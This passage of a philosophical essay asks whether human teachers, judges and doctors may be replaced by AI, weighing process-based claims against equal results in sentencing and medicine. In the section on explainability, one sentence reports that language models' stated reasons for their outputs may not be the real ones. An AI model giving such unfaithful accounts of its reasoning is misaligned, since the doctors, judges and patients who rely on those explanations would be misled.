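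Ben-Moshe therefore treats friendship as an ideal. The doctor should be a friend *to* the patient, caring about her and deliberating with her as an equal, though the patient need not be a friend in return. This ideal gives hospitals some reason to leave doctors time for this, but it is hardly a reason to forbid a machine from treating a sprained ankle. A patient treated by a machine would have nobody to thank, except perhaps some distant engineers, which some patients would regret and others would find a relief.

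### If the machine isn't teaching

A defender of human teachers might argue from what teaching is rather than from a duty. According to this constitutive claim, teaching is something one person does with another, so a program that helps a class pass algebra has not taught them.

Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a practice gives this some support. MacIntyre defines a practice as a cooperative human activity with its own standards of excellence, and with goods that people achieve by trying to meet those standards. Ben-Moshe uses the idea to explain why a surgeon might refuse to amputate a healthy leg that feels alien to the patient. The surgeon has the skill and the patient might feel better, but the operation may not serve the ends of medicine. However, because MacIntyre defines a practice as a human activity, it follows trivially that a machine working alone does not engage in one.

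Even if the constitutive claim is true, arguments of this form face an objection from David Enoch, which *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* describes and tries to answer. Constitutivists hope to derive reasons for action from what it is to be an agent. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who lacks the essential features of agency but otherwise resembles an agent as closely as possible, and asks why anyone should be an agent instead. Similarly, a chess player has to follow the rules for moving a bishop, but those rules don't give anyone a reason to play chess rather than a similar game.

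A school can agree that what the program does is not teaching and still buy it, if pupils learn the same algebra from it as they would from a teacher, at half the price.

*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* replies that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a teacher shouldn't hand out grades at random, whether or not she had any reason to go into teaching. But this reply applies only to people who are already teaching, and a school choosing between a teacher and a program is choosing which activity to take up. A school can also give up teaching much more easily than a person can give up being an agent, so Enoch's objection is stronger here than it is against constitutivism about agency.

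To answer this challenge, the defender needs a reason to want the activity that includes a human, such as a good that the other activity lacks. In Smith's case this is easy, because a machine in his place may not be a friend, and people have good reason to want friends. In teaching, the defender has to name the good. Pupils learning to argue is a result, which a machine might also achieve. An adult's interest in how a child thinks may be more than a result, but then the defence depends on that interest, and it does not matter whether shmeaching counts as teaching.

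The definition matters more when someone has a right to the activity. A lender can refuse a cow from a borrower who owes her money, even if the cow is worth as much as the debt. Similarly, a school that has promised lessons from a teacher does not keep its promise by shmeaching, even if the pupils learn just as much. But if it promised only that they would learn algebra, it has kept its promise. The defender must therefore show that the school owes its pupils teaching, and Susskind would answer that they want knowledge, not teachers.

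The nature of an activity also matters when the activity is supposed to justify a harm. A state may lock people up as punishment but not for convenience. If a machine's sentence were not punishment, the state could not dismiss the difference as one of terminology, because it would need another justification for keeping the prisoner in a cell.

### Strangers, bad relationships and new job descriptions

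The duties within a relationship can't explain why the relationship ought to begin. If a clinic replaces a therapist with a program after two years, the patient loses someone who knows her and may have promised to see the treatment through. But a new patient who starts with the program has no therapist to lose. She can't demand one on the ground that a therapist would owe her attention, any more than a lonely person can demand a friend on the ground that friends owe each other visits.

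Roles create duties to more people than friendships do, including strangers. Moreau notes that in many cultures a person becomes a host, willingly or not, when a stranger turns up at the door. A doctor on duty likewise owes care to whoever comes in next, but this presupposes that there is a doctor on duty, which is what the hospital has to decide. The institution may already have a relationship with the person. Lord Sumption points out that the law requires parents to entrust their children to a school, though the school may keep its duty while handing over the work. On Tasioulas's view, officials and citizens already owe each other reciprocity as members of one community. This duty concerns citizens in general and needs no personal bond.

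A brief relationship can carry heavy duties if one side has enough power. An anesthetist may meet a patient for only five minutes before taking charge of her breathing. A bad relationship doesn't release the powerful side from its duties either, so a teacher who dislikes a pupil still owes him proper lessons. But a pupil treated with contempt might sensibly prefer to be taught by a computer program, and since the duty is owed to him, his preference should count. It would be perverse to keep him with that teacher for the sake of their relationship.

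The hardest case for this source is a role that an institution can redesign. Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, describes a financial adviser who must put clients into high-risk investments to pass probation. The job description hardly seems to settle whether the adviser ought to do it, and the firm should probably change the job. Institutions can also change roles without correcting any wrong. When New Zealand's Parliament allowed the ministry to automate decisions, it in effect allowed the ministry to rewrite the welfare officer's job. If the officer's duty to decide came only from that job, the duty disappears when the job is rewritten, and the childcare applicant can't complain that an officer neglected it. She needs a reason from outside the role to object to the change.

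Even medicine may be open to this kind of change. Ben-Moshe thinks medical professionals, other professionals and patients construct its norms together, in light of the broad aim of benefiting people who need treatment. Ben-Moshe also allows that AI may transform the craft and realize its ideals in new ways. If so, the claim that medicine needs a human doctor could be true now and later become false because those people changed their minds.

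There are limits on how a role may be designed. Moreau holds that no role can create a moral duty that fails to respect the equal value of everyone's life, including the life of the person in the role. An institution that makes people depend on it also can't fairly leave them with nobody who owes them care, though it may be enough for the institution itself to owe it. Within those limits, a role binds the people who hold it much more firmly than the people who design it. A judge who secretly let a program decide her cases would betray her office even if every sentence were right, but a parliament that openly gave the same cases to the program would not be betraying an office it held. Anyone who thinks the parliament would still act wrongly has to explain why it may not give sentencing to a machine.

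## Sentencing and the authority to condemn

A criminal sentence condemns what the offender did as well as imposing a penalty. If one woman pays $200 for parking in the wrong place and another pays $200 for shoplifting, they lose the same amount, but the shoplifter has also heard a court condemn what she did. A parliament might defend giving sentencing to a machine on the ground that a program can work out the number of months or dollars as well as a judge can, but that argument addresses only the penalty.

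### What a sentence does besides fixing a penalty

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that condemnation separates punishment from mere penalties such as parking tickets. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*, philosophers have widely accepted this point. Feinberg thought that condemnation lets the state disown a crime with authority and show that it does not tolerate such conduct. Victims have a stake in this too, because a state that never punished assault would seem to regard attacks on them as a minor matter.

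In *Does predictive sentencing make sense?*, Castro, Rubel and Schwartz (2024) define punishment as harm that authorized officials intentionally impose in response to an offense and that expresses disapproval. The same harm imposed without authority is vigilantism. The disapproval distinguishes punishment from a court order to pay a debt, which may leave someone worse off but doesn't condemn him for owing the money. The definition leaves open what justifies punishment, so people who think prisons exist only to deter crime can accept it. But it supports one step of the constitutive claim, because a sentence that could not condemn would not be punishment.

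The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that the severity of a punishment also shows an offender *how* wrong his act was. If a court gave the same prison term to a cigarette thief and a racist murderer, both the thief and the murdered man's family could complain.

Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, argues that the trial has the related purpose of calling an alleged wrongdoer to account, and that the defendant should take an active part in it. A guilty man who is convicted without an effective chance to take part in his trial still seems to have a complaint, even though the verdict is correct. Legal systems also make special provision for defendants who are unfit to plead because they lack the capacities needed to take part. If a trial were only a way of finding out who committed the crime, an accurate trial could go ahead without them.

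This leaves open who must pass sentence, but a person who answers for a crime has to answer *to* someone. In the welfare office, an official had to answer to the applicant. In a criminal court, the defendant also has to answer to the community, which he can do only if someone there can accept or reject his answer on the community's behalf. A burglar who explained himself to a ticket machine would not have answered to anyone. A program that replied intelligently would be better, but the community still might not have heard him.

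A judge who has the defendant in front of her may also come to see him differently. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, van Grunsven (2026) argues that law at its best helps people see each other as persons with rich inner lives, and that AI threatens this. People keep changing, so anyone with a fixed picture of a person misperceives him. This is a good reason for judges to meet the people they sentence, but much of it concerns results, since the hope is that judges and the public will learn to see people better. Van Grunsven also accepts that humans fail at this all the time, particularly with autistic, disabled and Black people.

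### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

The philosopher Isaac Taylor uses the idea of condemnation to argue for limits on sentencing software. Taylor imagines two judges. Judge Judy weighs everything relevant to a case and decides the sentence herself. Judge Joe consults a program called ProTRACTOR and always imposes the sentence it recommends, without using his own judgment. ProTRACTOR identifies the appropriate sentence as well as Judy does. Taylor thinks Joe's court still lacks something valuable, so the objection passes the equal-results test by design.

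The argument starts from the claim that the sentencing process is itself a way of condemning the offender. If Judy gives a robber a term near the legal maximum because he showed no concern for anyone's safety, she expresses the view that his crime was worse than most robberies. This requires someone in a position to condemn him and other people who can observe it. Joe also sits in open court, but he did not decide that this robber deserved seven years rather than five. He can answer for his decision to rely on ProTRACTOR, but not for the particular sentence. If the program had a racial bias that nobody could have detected, the biased sentences would not reflect Joe's values. Taylor concludes that the sentences are not really Joe's, and so don't express condemnation by him.

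One remedy is for Joe to treat the recommendation as advice and make up his own mind. Taylor calls this "meaningful judicial control" but worries that it may be hard to achieve, because people tend to trust a program's recommendations too much. Taylor therefore borrows an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons, that people can control a system while designing it. If staff at a public agency write a program to give longer sentences for crimes they consider worse, they may be condemning those crimes through the program. But programmers at a private company have no more standing to condemn a robber for the community than his neighbors do. Taylor settles on "meaningful public control", which requires people with standing to act for the political community to retain moral responsibility for every sentence.

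This principle limits sentencing algorithms without banning them. A company may write the software, provided that public bodies control closely enough what it does. Systems that learn from data are more of a problem because no programmer chose the rules they follow, so officials would need a way to understand how they work. But if officials understand the program and control what it does, the principle doesn't strictly require a human judge in each case. It could be enough for humans to be what Baum and Laux call anticipatory overseers, who set the system's limits beforehand.

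### Whether Joe condemns anyone

Jesper Ryberg, a philosopher who writes on punishment, doubts that the sentencing process needs to condemn. He also doubts that Joe fails to condemn.

Ryberg points out that someone who values condemnation for its effects needs evidence that condemnation *at sentencing* has good effects beyond those of the conviction and the punishment. Taylor gives none. Even if it had such effects, faster, cheaper and more uniform sentencing might outweigh them. Retributivists, who think that offenders deserve punishment, have no obvious need for the premise either. If a robber deserves the condemnation that two years in prison conveys, a court can convey it by imposing the two years.

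Ryberg imagines both Joe and Judy telling an offender that what he did was wrong and that he will therefore spend a year in prison. The offender and the public take both statements as condemnation. ProTRACTOR may be opaque, but nobody can inspect what goes on in Judy's brain either. Disapproval may not distinguish the two judges. Experienced judges probably feel little about most petty thefts, and may pity a defendant they sentence. Joe also knows about the crime from the trial, so he may disapprove of it as much as Judy does.

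Ryberg also denies that a judge has to rely on her own reasoning and values to condemn an offender. Some countries have fixed fines for minor shoplifting, and a judge who imposes one still condemns the thief. An American judge who applies a "three strikes" law she thinks too harsh also condemns the offender. Joe likewise remains a public official when he follows a program. Ryberg compares him to a president who apologizes to a minority the state has mistreated and lets an algorithm calculate their compensation. It would be odd to say the algorithm had undermined the apology.

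Ryberg has the stronger argument on whether Joe condemns the offender at all. Condemning someone on behalf of a community is an official act, like marrying a couple, which a registrar can do just as effectively when bored as when moved.

Taylor's argument is stronger when it concerns *how severely* Joe condemns him. A conviction for robbery doesn't distinguish a bad robbery from a worse one. The length of the punishment does, but the court sets that length at sentencing. So even if the punishment already condemns, as Ryberg suggests, we still need to know who meant it to be that long. With a fixed fine or a three-strikes law, the legislature did, which fits Taylor's principle of public control quite well. The president's apology also helps Ryberg's case less than it seems to. Ryberg admits that compensation of ten dollars might make the apology seem insincere, so the amount must be part of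 the message. If the president had no idea why the victims had received $40,000 and not twice that, the apology would still be real, but the president could hardly claim that the sum showed how seriously the state took the wrong.

Ryberg could answer that people will see seven years as harsher condemnation than five no matter who chose the number. They probably will, but most of them will also assume that somebody thought this robbery deserved seven years, and in Joe's court perhaps nobody did. Joe can fix this and still use ProTRACTOR. He could study the case, ask himself whether seven years is a fair measure of this robbery, and adopt the recommendation if he thinks it is. Similarly, we hold politicians to what they say in speeches that other people wrote, though we expect them to have read the speeches first. Taylor's argument is therefore a good reason for an official to consider and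 adopt a sentence, but a poor reason to stop a program from proposing it.

Both philosophers suppose that ProTRACTOR is as good as Judy. In *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ryberg argues that we largely lack the ethical theory to tell whether a real program was as good as a judge. Part of the difficulty is that ranking crimes is easier than deciding how much punishment each deserves. *Beyond “Fairness”* (Sabera, 2025) calls the ranking "ordinal" proportionality and the amount "cardinal" proportionality. Nearly everyone agrees that murder deserves more than theft, but it is much harder to say how many years a theft deserves. If nothing settles the exact number, a community partly has to *decide* how severely to condemn theft, and no program can discover the answer. Who decides then matters more, but it may be best for a legislature to set one scale for everyone rather than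 for each judge to choose her own.

### A human authority or only a public one

*Reclaiming the Public* (Dorfman and Harel, 2024) offers a fuller theory of who has standing to condemn. It argues that public institutions act in citizens' name, not merely for their benefit, and that some goods, including criminal punishment, are "inherently public" because their value depends on a public body providing them. On this view, a private prison guard is the prisoner's equal, so he has no authority to judge in the public's name what the prisoner did or how to discipline him. *The Case Against Privatization* (Dorfman and Harel, 2012) had earlier argued that a private individual may do exactly what the state orders without acting as the state's agent. The state would then not have condemned the prisoner, even if he spent the same number of years in the same sort of cell.

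A real court has accepted an argument of this kind. In 2009, Israel's Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed a private prison. As the American law professor Alexander Volokh (2026) describes in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, the court thought that a company run for profit would violate prisoners' human rights by holding them, even if it treated them exactly as a public prison would. (This Volokh, who is critical of the ruling, is not the Eugene Volokh who would appoint Judge Robby.)

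The court's reason doesn't apply to a program that belongs to a justice ministry and makes no profit. Dorfman and Harel recognize this, and accept that a government could program an AI system to serve the general interest. They object that its decisions would still be made "for us but not by us". In their view, a decision counts as public only if people can understand the reasons for it, take part in making it, and challenge it. Their chapter *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) argues that AI algorithms often fail to meet these conditions, and that the failure is structural rather than temporary.

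None of the three conditions explicitly requires a human being. A company director hired by the state to sentence robbers would be human but would still lack public standing. Suppose a legislature debates and publishes a table of sentences, a program finds the right row for each offender, and anyone can appeal to a court. People can understand the reasons, they took part through their representatives, and they can challenge the result. It is hard to see why having a program rather than a clerk look up the sentence would make it less public. An inexplicable neural network and a judge who kept her reasons to herself would both fail the first condition.

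Dorfman and Harel also argue that officials act for the public because they belong to a "community of practice" whose members work out together what the public interest requires and stay open to guidance from politicians. A sentencing program is not a member of such a community in any ordinary sense, but the people who set its rules and adopt its results can be. The theory therefore supports having public officials in charge of sentencing, but it doesn't by itself show that one of them must approve every sentence.

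The theory itself is also open to doubt. Alexander Volokh questions whether anyone can speak in the name of citizens who disagree as much as real citizens do. Juries are another difficulty, because politicians are not supposed to guide a jury's verdict, yet hardly anyone denies that a jury can speak for the community. Volokh also notes that economists of law often regard punishment as a way to discourage crime, and who imposes it as a matter of convenience. Someone who takes that view will see no loss in Joe's court either, and can count the stigma of a conviction as one more deterrent, although the stigma would presumably fade if people stopped believing that anyone had condemned the offender.

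The legal philosopher John Gardner, whose reply to Dorfman and Harel is reviewed in Jotwell, thought it futile to look for a conceptual barrier to privatization. He was more worried that a country could hand over one service after another, each for good reasons, and end up with a different system of government. A country could automate its courts in the same piecemeal way. The result would be bad, but nobody would notice it by comparing a program's sentences with a judge's.

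A public authority can also lack the standing to condemn. The philosopher Tommie Shelby argues that this may happen when a state is complicit in the crimes it punishes. A human judge would then have no more standing to condemn than a program. Taylor replies that public control is still worth having in such a state, because it makes the hypocrisy easier to see.

### Risk scores and sentencing software in court

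American courts have mostly used software to predict what offenders will do, not to choose their sentences. COMPAS, the best-known tool, uses answers to 137 questions to rate someone's risk of reoffending on a ten-point scale. Castro and colleagues discuss the case of Paul Zilly, who was convicted in Wisconsin in 2013 of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. His lawyer and the prosecutor had agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge then saw Zilly's forecast, described it as "about as bad as it could be" and sentenced him to two years in state prison.

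A human judge made up his own mind about Zilly's sentence, but that didn't help Zilly. Castro and colleagues argue that no plausible theory of punishment supports adding time to a sentence because of a forecast. The extra time is a response to crimes that Zilly had not committed, so it can't condemn him for anything he did. It may not prevent much crime either. In one review they cite, the best estimate of the effect of additional incarceration on crime in the United States is zero. Sabera objects even to fair and accurate forecasts, because they disregard a person's ability to reflect on his inclinations and control them. But these are objections to the basis of the sentence. A judge who added a year because of a hunch about what Zilly would do would have wronged him in the same way, so the objections give no reason to prefer a human.

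In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that the use of COMPAS at his sentencing violated his right to due process, partly because its maker kept the formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the tool. A judge may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. This rule resembles Taylor's meaningful judicial control and has the same weakness, because a judge who has just read that a man is dangerous will seldom have trouble finding other reasons for a severe sentence.

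Malaysian courts have gone beyond prediction and used software that recommends sentences for rape and drug possession, though the judge may depart from them. China's government has said it intends to build "intelligent courts" that use AI in judicial decisions, including sentencing, but its Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI may assist judges, not decide in their place. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in 2025, makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name, including anything they prepared with AI. Such rules keep a human judge formally in charge, but they can't ensure that the judge considers whether the sentence fits the crime.

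The experiments of 2025 and 2026 don't settle how much that matters. The formalism that Posner and Saran found in GPT-4o would help a court rank crimes fairly, but a judge should sometimes consider what sort of person she is condemning. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found that a cursory human review satisfied most people, which helps Ryberg because it suggests that the public would accept Joe. But the participants were asked about fairness, not about whether a sentence from Joe would convey to a robber how wrong his crime was.

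### What a defendant may waive

The objection to Joe still holds when the results are equal, and it concerns others besides the defendant. An assault victim has a complaint if nobody can tell her why the state treats the assault as a two-year crime, even if two years is the right sentence. The public has a complaint too, since Joe speaks in its name. In this way condemnation differs from recognition respect, which the court owes to the person it is judging.

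A nominal human doesn't meet the objection, because Joe is one. Another public body, such as a jury or a panel of officials, could meet it if it considered the case and adopted the sentence, but a private arbitrator could not, however wise. For petty offenses with a fixed fine, the legislature has already decided how severely to condemn the offender, and a program could apply its decision. For most serious crimes, the law leaves a choice of sentence, so somebody has to judge how bad the particular crime was. For now that has to be a human, for the same reason that a human has to answer for the decision. Because the sentence may be prison, the human has to consider it before it takes effect.

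Defendants can already give up a trial by pleading guilty, and some can choose a judge instead of a jury. A defendant can therefore probably waive what the court owes to him, such as the chance to speak to a person before he hears his sentence. But he can't waive what it owes to his victim and the public, any more than he could arrange for his brother to sentence him. If he asks for ProTRACTOR because he thinks the judge is prejudiced, the court could let the program propose a sentence and have a different official decide whether to adopt it. A human would then still judge how wrong his crime was, even though he had given up his hearing before one.

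## Medicine and the patient's claim on a doctor

Defendants don't seek prison sentences, but most patients go to a doctor because they want to get better. If a machine could make them better just as often, it is not obvious what more they could demand. Plato raised much the same question about two kinds of human doctor.

### Plato's two doctors

In *Laws*, Plato contrasts the doctors who treat slaves with those who treat free citizens. The citizens' doctor explains the illness and waits for the patient's agreement, while the slaves' doctor does neither, a contrast Tasioulas used against machine judges. Plato adds that the slaves' doctor never lets a patient talk about his complaint and gives his orders "like a tyrant" before rushing off to the next patient, whereas the citizens' doctor questions both the patient and his friends.

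Later in the dialogue, Plato imagines the slaves' doctor overhearing the other doctor at work. The slaves' doctor would burst out laughing and say that a sick man wants to get well, not to become a doctor. Plato's main speaker concedes that "perhaps" he would be right. Susskind made the same point when he told the neurosurgeons that patients want health.

The citizens' doctor gives his patient a cure and also the chance to describe what is wrong, understand what is happening to him and say no. Some of this improves results, since people who understand a treatment are more likely to keep to it. But even if both doctors cured everyone, the slaves' doctor would still have treated people without asking whether they agreed, so that complaint passes the equal-results test. It doesn't support requiring a human, though, because both of Plato's doctors are human. A program that questioned a patient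 for an hour, answered everything she asked and waited for her agreement would be more like the citizens' doctor than a surgeon who gave her four minutes.

### Four things a patient needs

Suppose a woman has a cough that won't go away, and a scan shows lung cancer. Someone or something has to identify the cancer, help her choose a treatment, tell her what she has and look after her for as long as the illness lasts.

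A patient's process-based claim to a human doctor is weakest for diagnosis, because whether she has cancer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. People don't feel wronged when a machine counts their blood cells. If a program reads her scan as well as a radiologist would, she loses only the attention of someone she would probably never have met.

The choice of treatment is different because it depends on what she values. Surgery may give her the best chance of a long life, while radiotherapy may leave her with enough breath to keep singing in a choir. A program may already favor one of these aims. IBM's Watson for Oncology prioritized length of life over quality of life, according to Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*. If a program chose for her, she could complain that she had no part in the decision, even if it picked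 the treatment she would have picked herself. She could make the same complaint about a surgeon who chose for her, so the human who has to take part in this decision is the patient.

She may also want advice from someone who can take responsibility for it. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) give the example of someone deciding whether to turn off their father's ventilator. They find it hard to imagine a machine helping with this decision, because we take moral advice seriously only from someone who can stand behind it, and a machine can't. This reason for wanting a human would hold even if the machine's advice were just as good. But a sister or a priest can also stand behind their advice. A doctor adds knowledge of how other patients fared, which a program could also provide.

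The case for a human is strongest when a doctor has bad news to break. If a program told the woman about her cancer as gently as the best oncologist would, and she coped just as well, many people would still think the hospital had treated her badly. One plausible explanation is that a person should not have to be alone when she learns she may soon die, and that a program, however gentle, leaves her alone. If so, she has a claim to company, which a nurse or her husband could provide, but not a claim to hear the news from a doctor. Some patients would rather read the result at home first.

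In continuing care, a patient's claim to a particular doctor depends on an existing relationship, as it did for the therapy patient whose clinic switched to a program. Sparrow and Hatherley argue more broadly that medicine is fundamentally a caring profession and that machines can't care. But they observe that nurses and allied health workers already provide most of the care that people express through touch and gesture. They expect AI to replace doctors' work long before nurses', because it handles data more easily than bodies. So a patient who wants a human to care for her may not be asking for a doctor. Sparrow and Hatherley also don't expect AI to give doctors much more time for patients, since hospitals may use any time it saves to treat more people.

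### Whether the doctor has to be able to explain

The philosopher Berman Chan argues that doctors should generally not rely on opaque AI systems, even reliable ones. Doctors owe patients effective care that respects their dignity and autonomy, and Chan thinks doctors can't give it unless they can explain their diagnoses and recommendations. If a doctor merely passes on an opaque system's recommendation, neither the doctor nor the system can explain it, so the patient gets less than the doctor owes her.

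Much of Chan's argument for this is about results. A patient who understands an upsetting diagnosis is less likely to deny it, and one who knows why she needs chemotherapy is more likely to endure the side effects. These reasons disappear if the results are equal. Chan also says that a patient who gets an informative answer keeps some dignity and control that she would lose if she heard only that the computer had decided. That reason remains even when the results are equal, but it supports requiring an explanation rather than a human. Chan more or less accepts this, saying that the argument would weaken if people found good ways to interpret AI systems.

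Chan makes two exceptions. A doctor may use an opaque system for suggestions that the doctor then confirms independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker. A doctor may also use one for a patient whose situation is dire, who has little to lose and who agrees to it.

In the best-known objection, the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they still can't say why lithium stabilizes mood. Chan replies that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows what sort of people took part in the trials and how many of them improved, and so has some basis for thinking it suits the patient. An opaque system might predict that a treatment will work without revealing which facts about the patient led to the prediction.

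This difference is real but smaller than Chan suggests. Researchers could run a trial of the AI system itself, and the doctor could then tell the patient that people of her age with her disease did better when their doctors followed its recommendations. The patient still wouldn't know why the system chose this treatment over another, but patients also take lithium without a full explanation of how it works.

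Newer systems can produce fluent explanations of their outputs, but experiments on language models have shown that the stated reasons may not be the real ones. This matters less for a diagnosis than for a judgment in court, because the evidence can justify a diagnosis even if the model reached it in some other way. If the stated reason for suspecting a tumor is a shadow on the scan, a radiologist can look at the shadow and a surgeon can take a biopsy.

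A doctor who doesn't check a tool's output may be worse than no doctor, because the patient thinks she is relying on medical judgment when nobody has exercised any. Gerdes (2025) warns of "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows a tool that nobody understands and the patient follows the doctor.

### Refusing the machine, and knowing about it

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They give three reasons. Doctors help patients form preferences and act on them, AI systems may be biased or opaque, and patients may have rational concerns about what AI will do to society, such as a fear that a few companies will come to control diagnosis. Ploug and Holm count a concern as rational if the patient can give a consistent explanation of how things might go wrong, and the explanation fits the scientific evidence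 and the judgment of reasonable, informed people.

Hatherley distinguishes a weak version of this right, which covers only diagnosis or planning done entirely by a machine, from a strong version, which covers any use of AI. Hatherley argues that the strong version is far too broad. Patients also have rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control costs by limiting treatment, but those concerns don't give them a right to opt out of it. The strong right would also be very hard to honor. If the software in every X-ray and ECG machine used AI, hospitals would have to keep a second set of machines for patients who objected.

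Hatherley's criticism mostly doesn't affect the weak version, which is the closest to a human-in-the-loop requirement. But a right to refuse a machine doesn't include a right to a human. A surgeon must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion, but the hospital doesn't have to find an equally effective alternative. Similarly, a patient may refuse an AI diagnosis without obliging the hospital to employ a radiologist for her. She needs a further argument for that, and she can't base it on her fears about society, because those are fears about results.

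Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, defend another right that is easier to satisfy. They think a patient whose doctors used AI should be able to get a second opinion, which need not come from a physician. This suggests that she needs an independent check. The Royal Society of Medicine reports, in *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, that Ploug, Holm and colleagues now also want patients to be able to request explanations and withdraw consent.

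Patients can't refuse something they don't know about, so a right to refuse seems to require doctors to disclose their use of AI. Most writers on the subject think doctors must disclose it, but Hatherley disagrees, at least where a system only advises a doctor who makes the decision.

In reply to the argument from risk, Hatherley says a hospital should fix an unreliable system or stop using it, not ask patients to accept the danger. Doctors also have biases, and nobody expects them to announce these. Some writers argue that AI is relevant to consent because many patients would decide differently if they knew about it. Hatherley answers that in a homophobic society many patients would decide differently if they knew their doctor was gay, but this would not oblige the doctor to tell them. To the argument that software has values built into it, the reply is that textbooks contain values too.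 Doctors may also draw on a half-remembered lecture, or on how their last thirty patients did, without listing these influences. Hatherley also thinks a duty to disclose could harm patients, because a hospital might treat disclosure as an excuse for using a bad system.

These are good arguments about advice that a doctor has properly considered. They don't justify lying to a patient who asks, and they don't apply where a machine makes the decision. A woman who wrongly believes a doctor chose her prescription can't give up her claim to a doctor, because she doesn't know there is anything to give up.

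### When the machine is better

Doctors sometimes object to AI because it threatens their freedom to decide. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, take this objection seriously but limit it. They distinguish a doctor's personal autonomy, which lets her refuse to perform an abortion on grounds of conscience, from her professional autonomy to judge what a patient needs. A patient may decide about her own life for bad reasons or none, but a doctor may not decide that way at work, because her professional autonomy exists only to serve the patient's health, well-being and wishes. If something else serves those ends better, it may justifiably limit the doctor's professional autonomy.

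Funer and Wiesing think that doctors still need this autonomy because current AI tools have limitations, such as gaps in their training data. To exercise it, doctors need enough information about the tool, the competence to combine its advice with what the patient wants, and real freedom to reject that advice. A rushed doctor may lack that freedom even if the rules grant it, because contradicting the machine takes more evidence than agreeing with it. This is a sensible defense of human doctors, but it depends on their autonomy leading to better results. If the machine had proved better, a doctor who still insisted on deciding for herself would be misusing her role.

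Sparrow and Hatherley go further, saying that doctors will have a duty to defer to machines wherever machines produce better outcomes. The US National Academies estimated in 2015 that 5% of American adults who seek outpatient care each year experience a diagnostic error, and that such errors contribute to about 10% of patient deaths. If a hospital has a program that would have found a tumor but leaves the scan to a radiologist who misses it, the patient will not be consoled that a human read the scan. Plato's citizens' doctor would also have failed a patient if he had talked with her well but prescribed the wrong treatment.

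But this reply applies only to tasks the machine does better. The hospital can use the program to find the tumor and still have a person tell her about it. Sparrow and Hatherley themselves think it might not be unreasonable for patients to prefer a cold machine that cures them to a kind doctor who may not. They add that patients will seldom face this choice, because people are more likely to follow advice from someone who seems to care.

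The law may push doctors in the same direction. It generally asks whether a doctor acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have in the circumstances. This standard protects doctors who don't use AI while most of their colleagues don't either, but it may count against them once AI is ordinary. Courts can even require more than doctors usually do. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held ophthalmologists liable for not giving a young woman a cheap, simple glaucoma test, although doctors did not routinely test people under forty. Few courts have followed that decision, but a patient whose doctor ignored a cheap and accurate program could make a similar argument. Funer and Wiesing warn that doctors who fear lawsuits may treat a program's recommendations as "quasi-commands" even when they have good reasons to depart from them.

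### How realistic equal results are

AI systems surpassed unaided doctors on difficult written cases some time ago. In 2025, Microsoft tested a diagnostic system on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, giving it information only as it asked questions and ordered tests. The system's most accurate version solved 85.5%. Practicing doctors averaged 20%, though they were generalists and Microsoft did not let them consult colleagues or textbooks.

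The evidence on doctors who work with AI is more mixed. In a 2024 American trial, 50 doctors scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored well above both groups. So putting a human in the loop may lose much of the AI's accuracy. But in a study of nearly 40,000 visits to Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, published in 2025, clinicians whose software warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. Their patients did not report significantly better outcomes.

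Patients who use AI without a clinician may do worse than the system's test scores suggest. When Oxford researchers gave medical scenarios to language models, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Members of the public who consulted the same models about the same scenarios did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Some left out important facts, and others did not use a correct suggestion.

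All these models are now old, and newer ones are considerably more capable, so it is realistic to assume that AI can diagnose at least as well as doctors from a good description of the case. This is less certain when someone first has to get that description from a frightened patient who doesn't know which of her symptoms matter. For now, that is a good reason to involve a clinician, but it is based on outcomes rather than process.

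### Utah's shrinking role for the doctor

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay $4.99, give some medical history and upload photographs of their faces. The system handles mild to moderate acne and prescribes only topical treatments. Anyone who needs another kind of drug, or doesn't improve, goes to a human clinician.

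*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which the doctor's role shrinks in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. From then on, physicians check only a weekly sample. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, however, told KSL that the second stage would cover roughly the next 500 patients, rather than end at the 500th. In Baum and Laux's terms, the physician starts as a gate and ends as an asynchronous overseer.

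This design makes sense if the physician is there to catch mistakes. Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 200 prescriptions, at random. The chance of seeing no such mistake is about 61% in the first 100 patients, but only about 8% in the first 500. A clean record is therefore much stronger evidence that the system is safe after the second stage than after the first, provided the reviewing physicians notice the mistakes. Nolla also says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

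The design makes no sense as a way to honor a process-based claim to a doctor's decision. If the 20th patient was entitled to have a doctor consider her case, so is the 600th, who is just as much a person. Five hundred successful prescriptions for other people can make Utah more confident in the machine, but they can't remove that entitlement.

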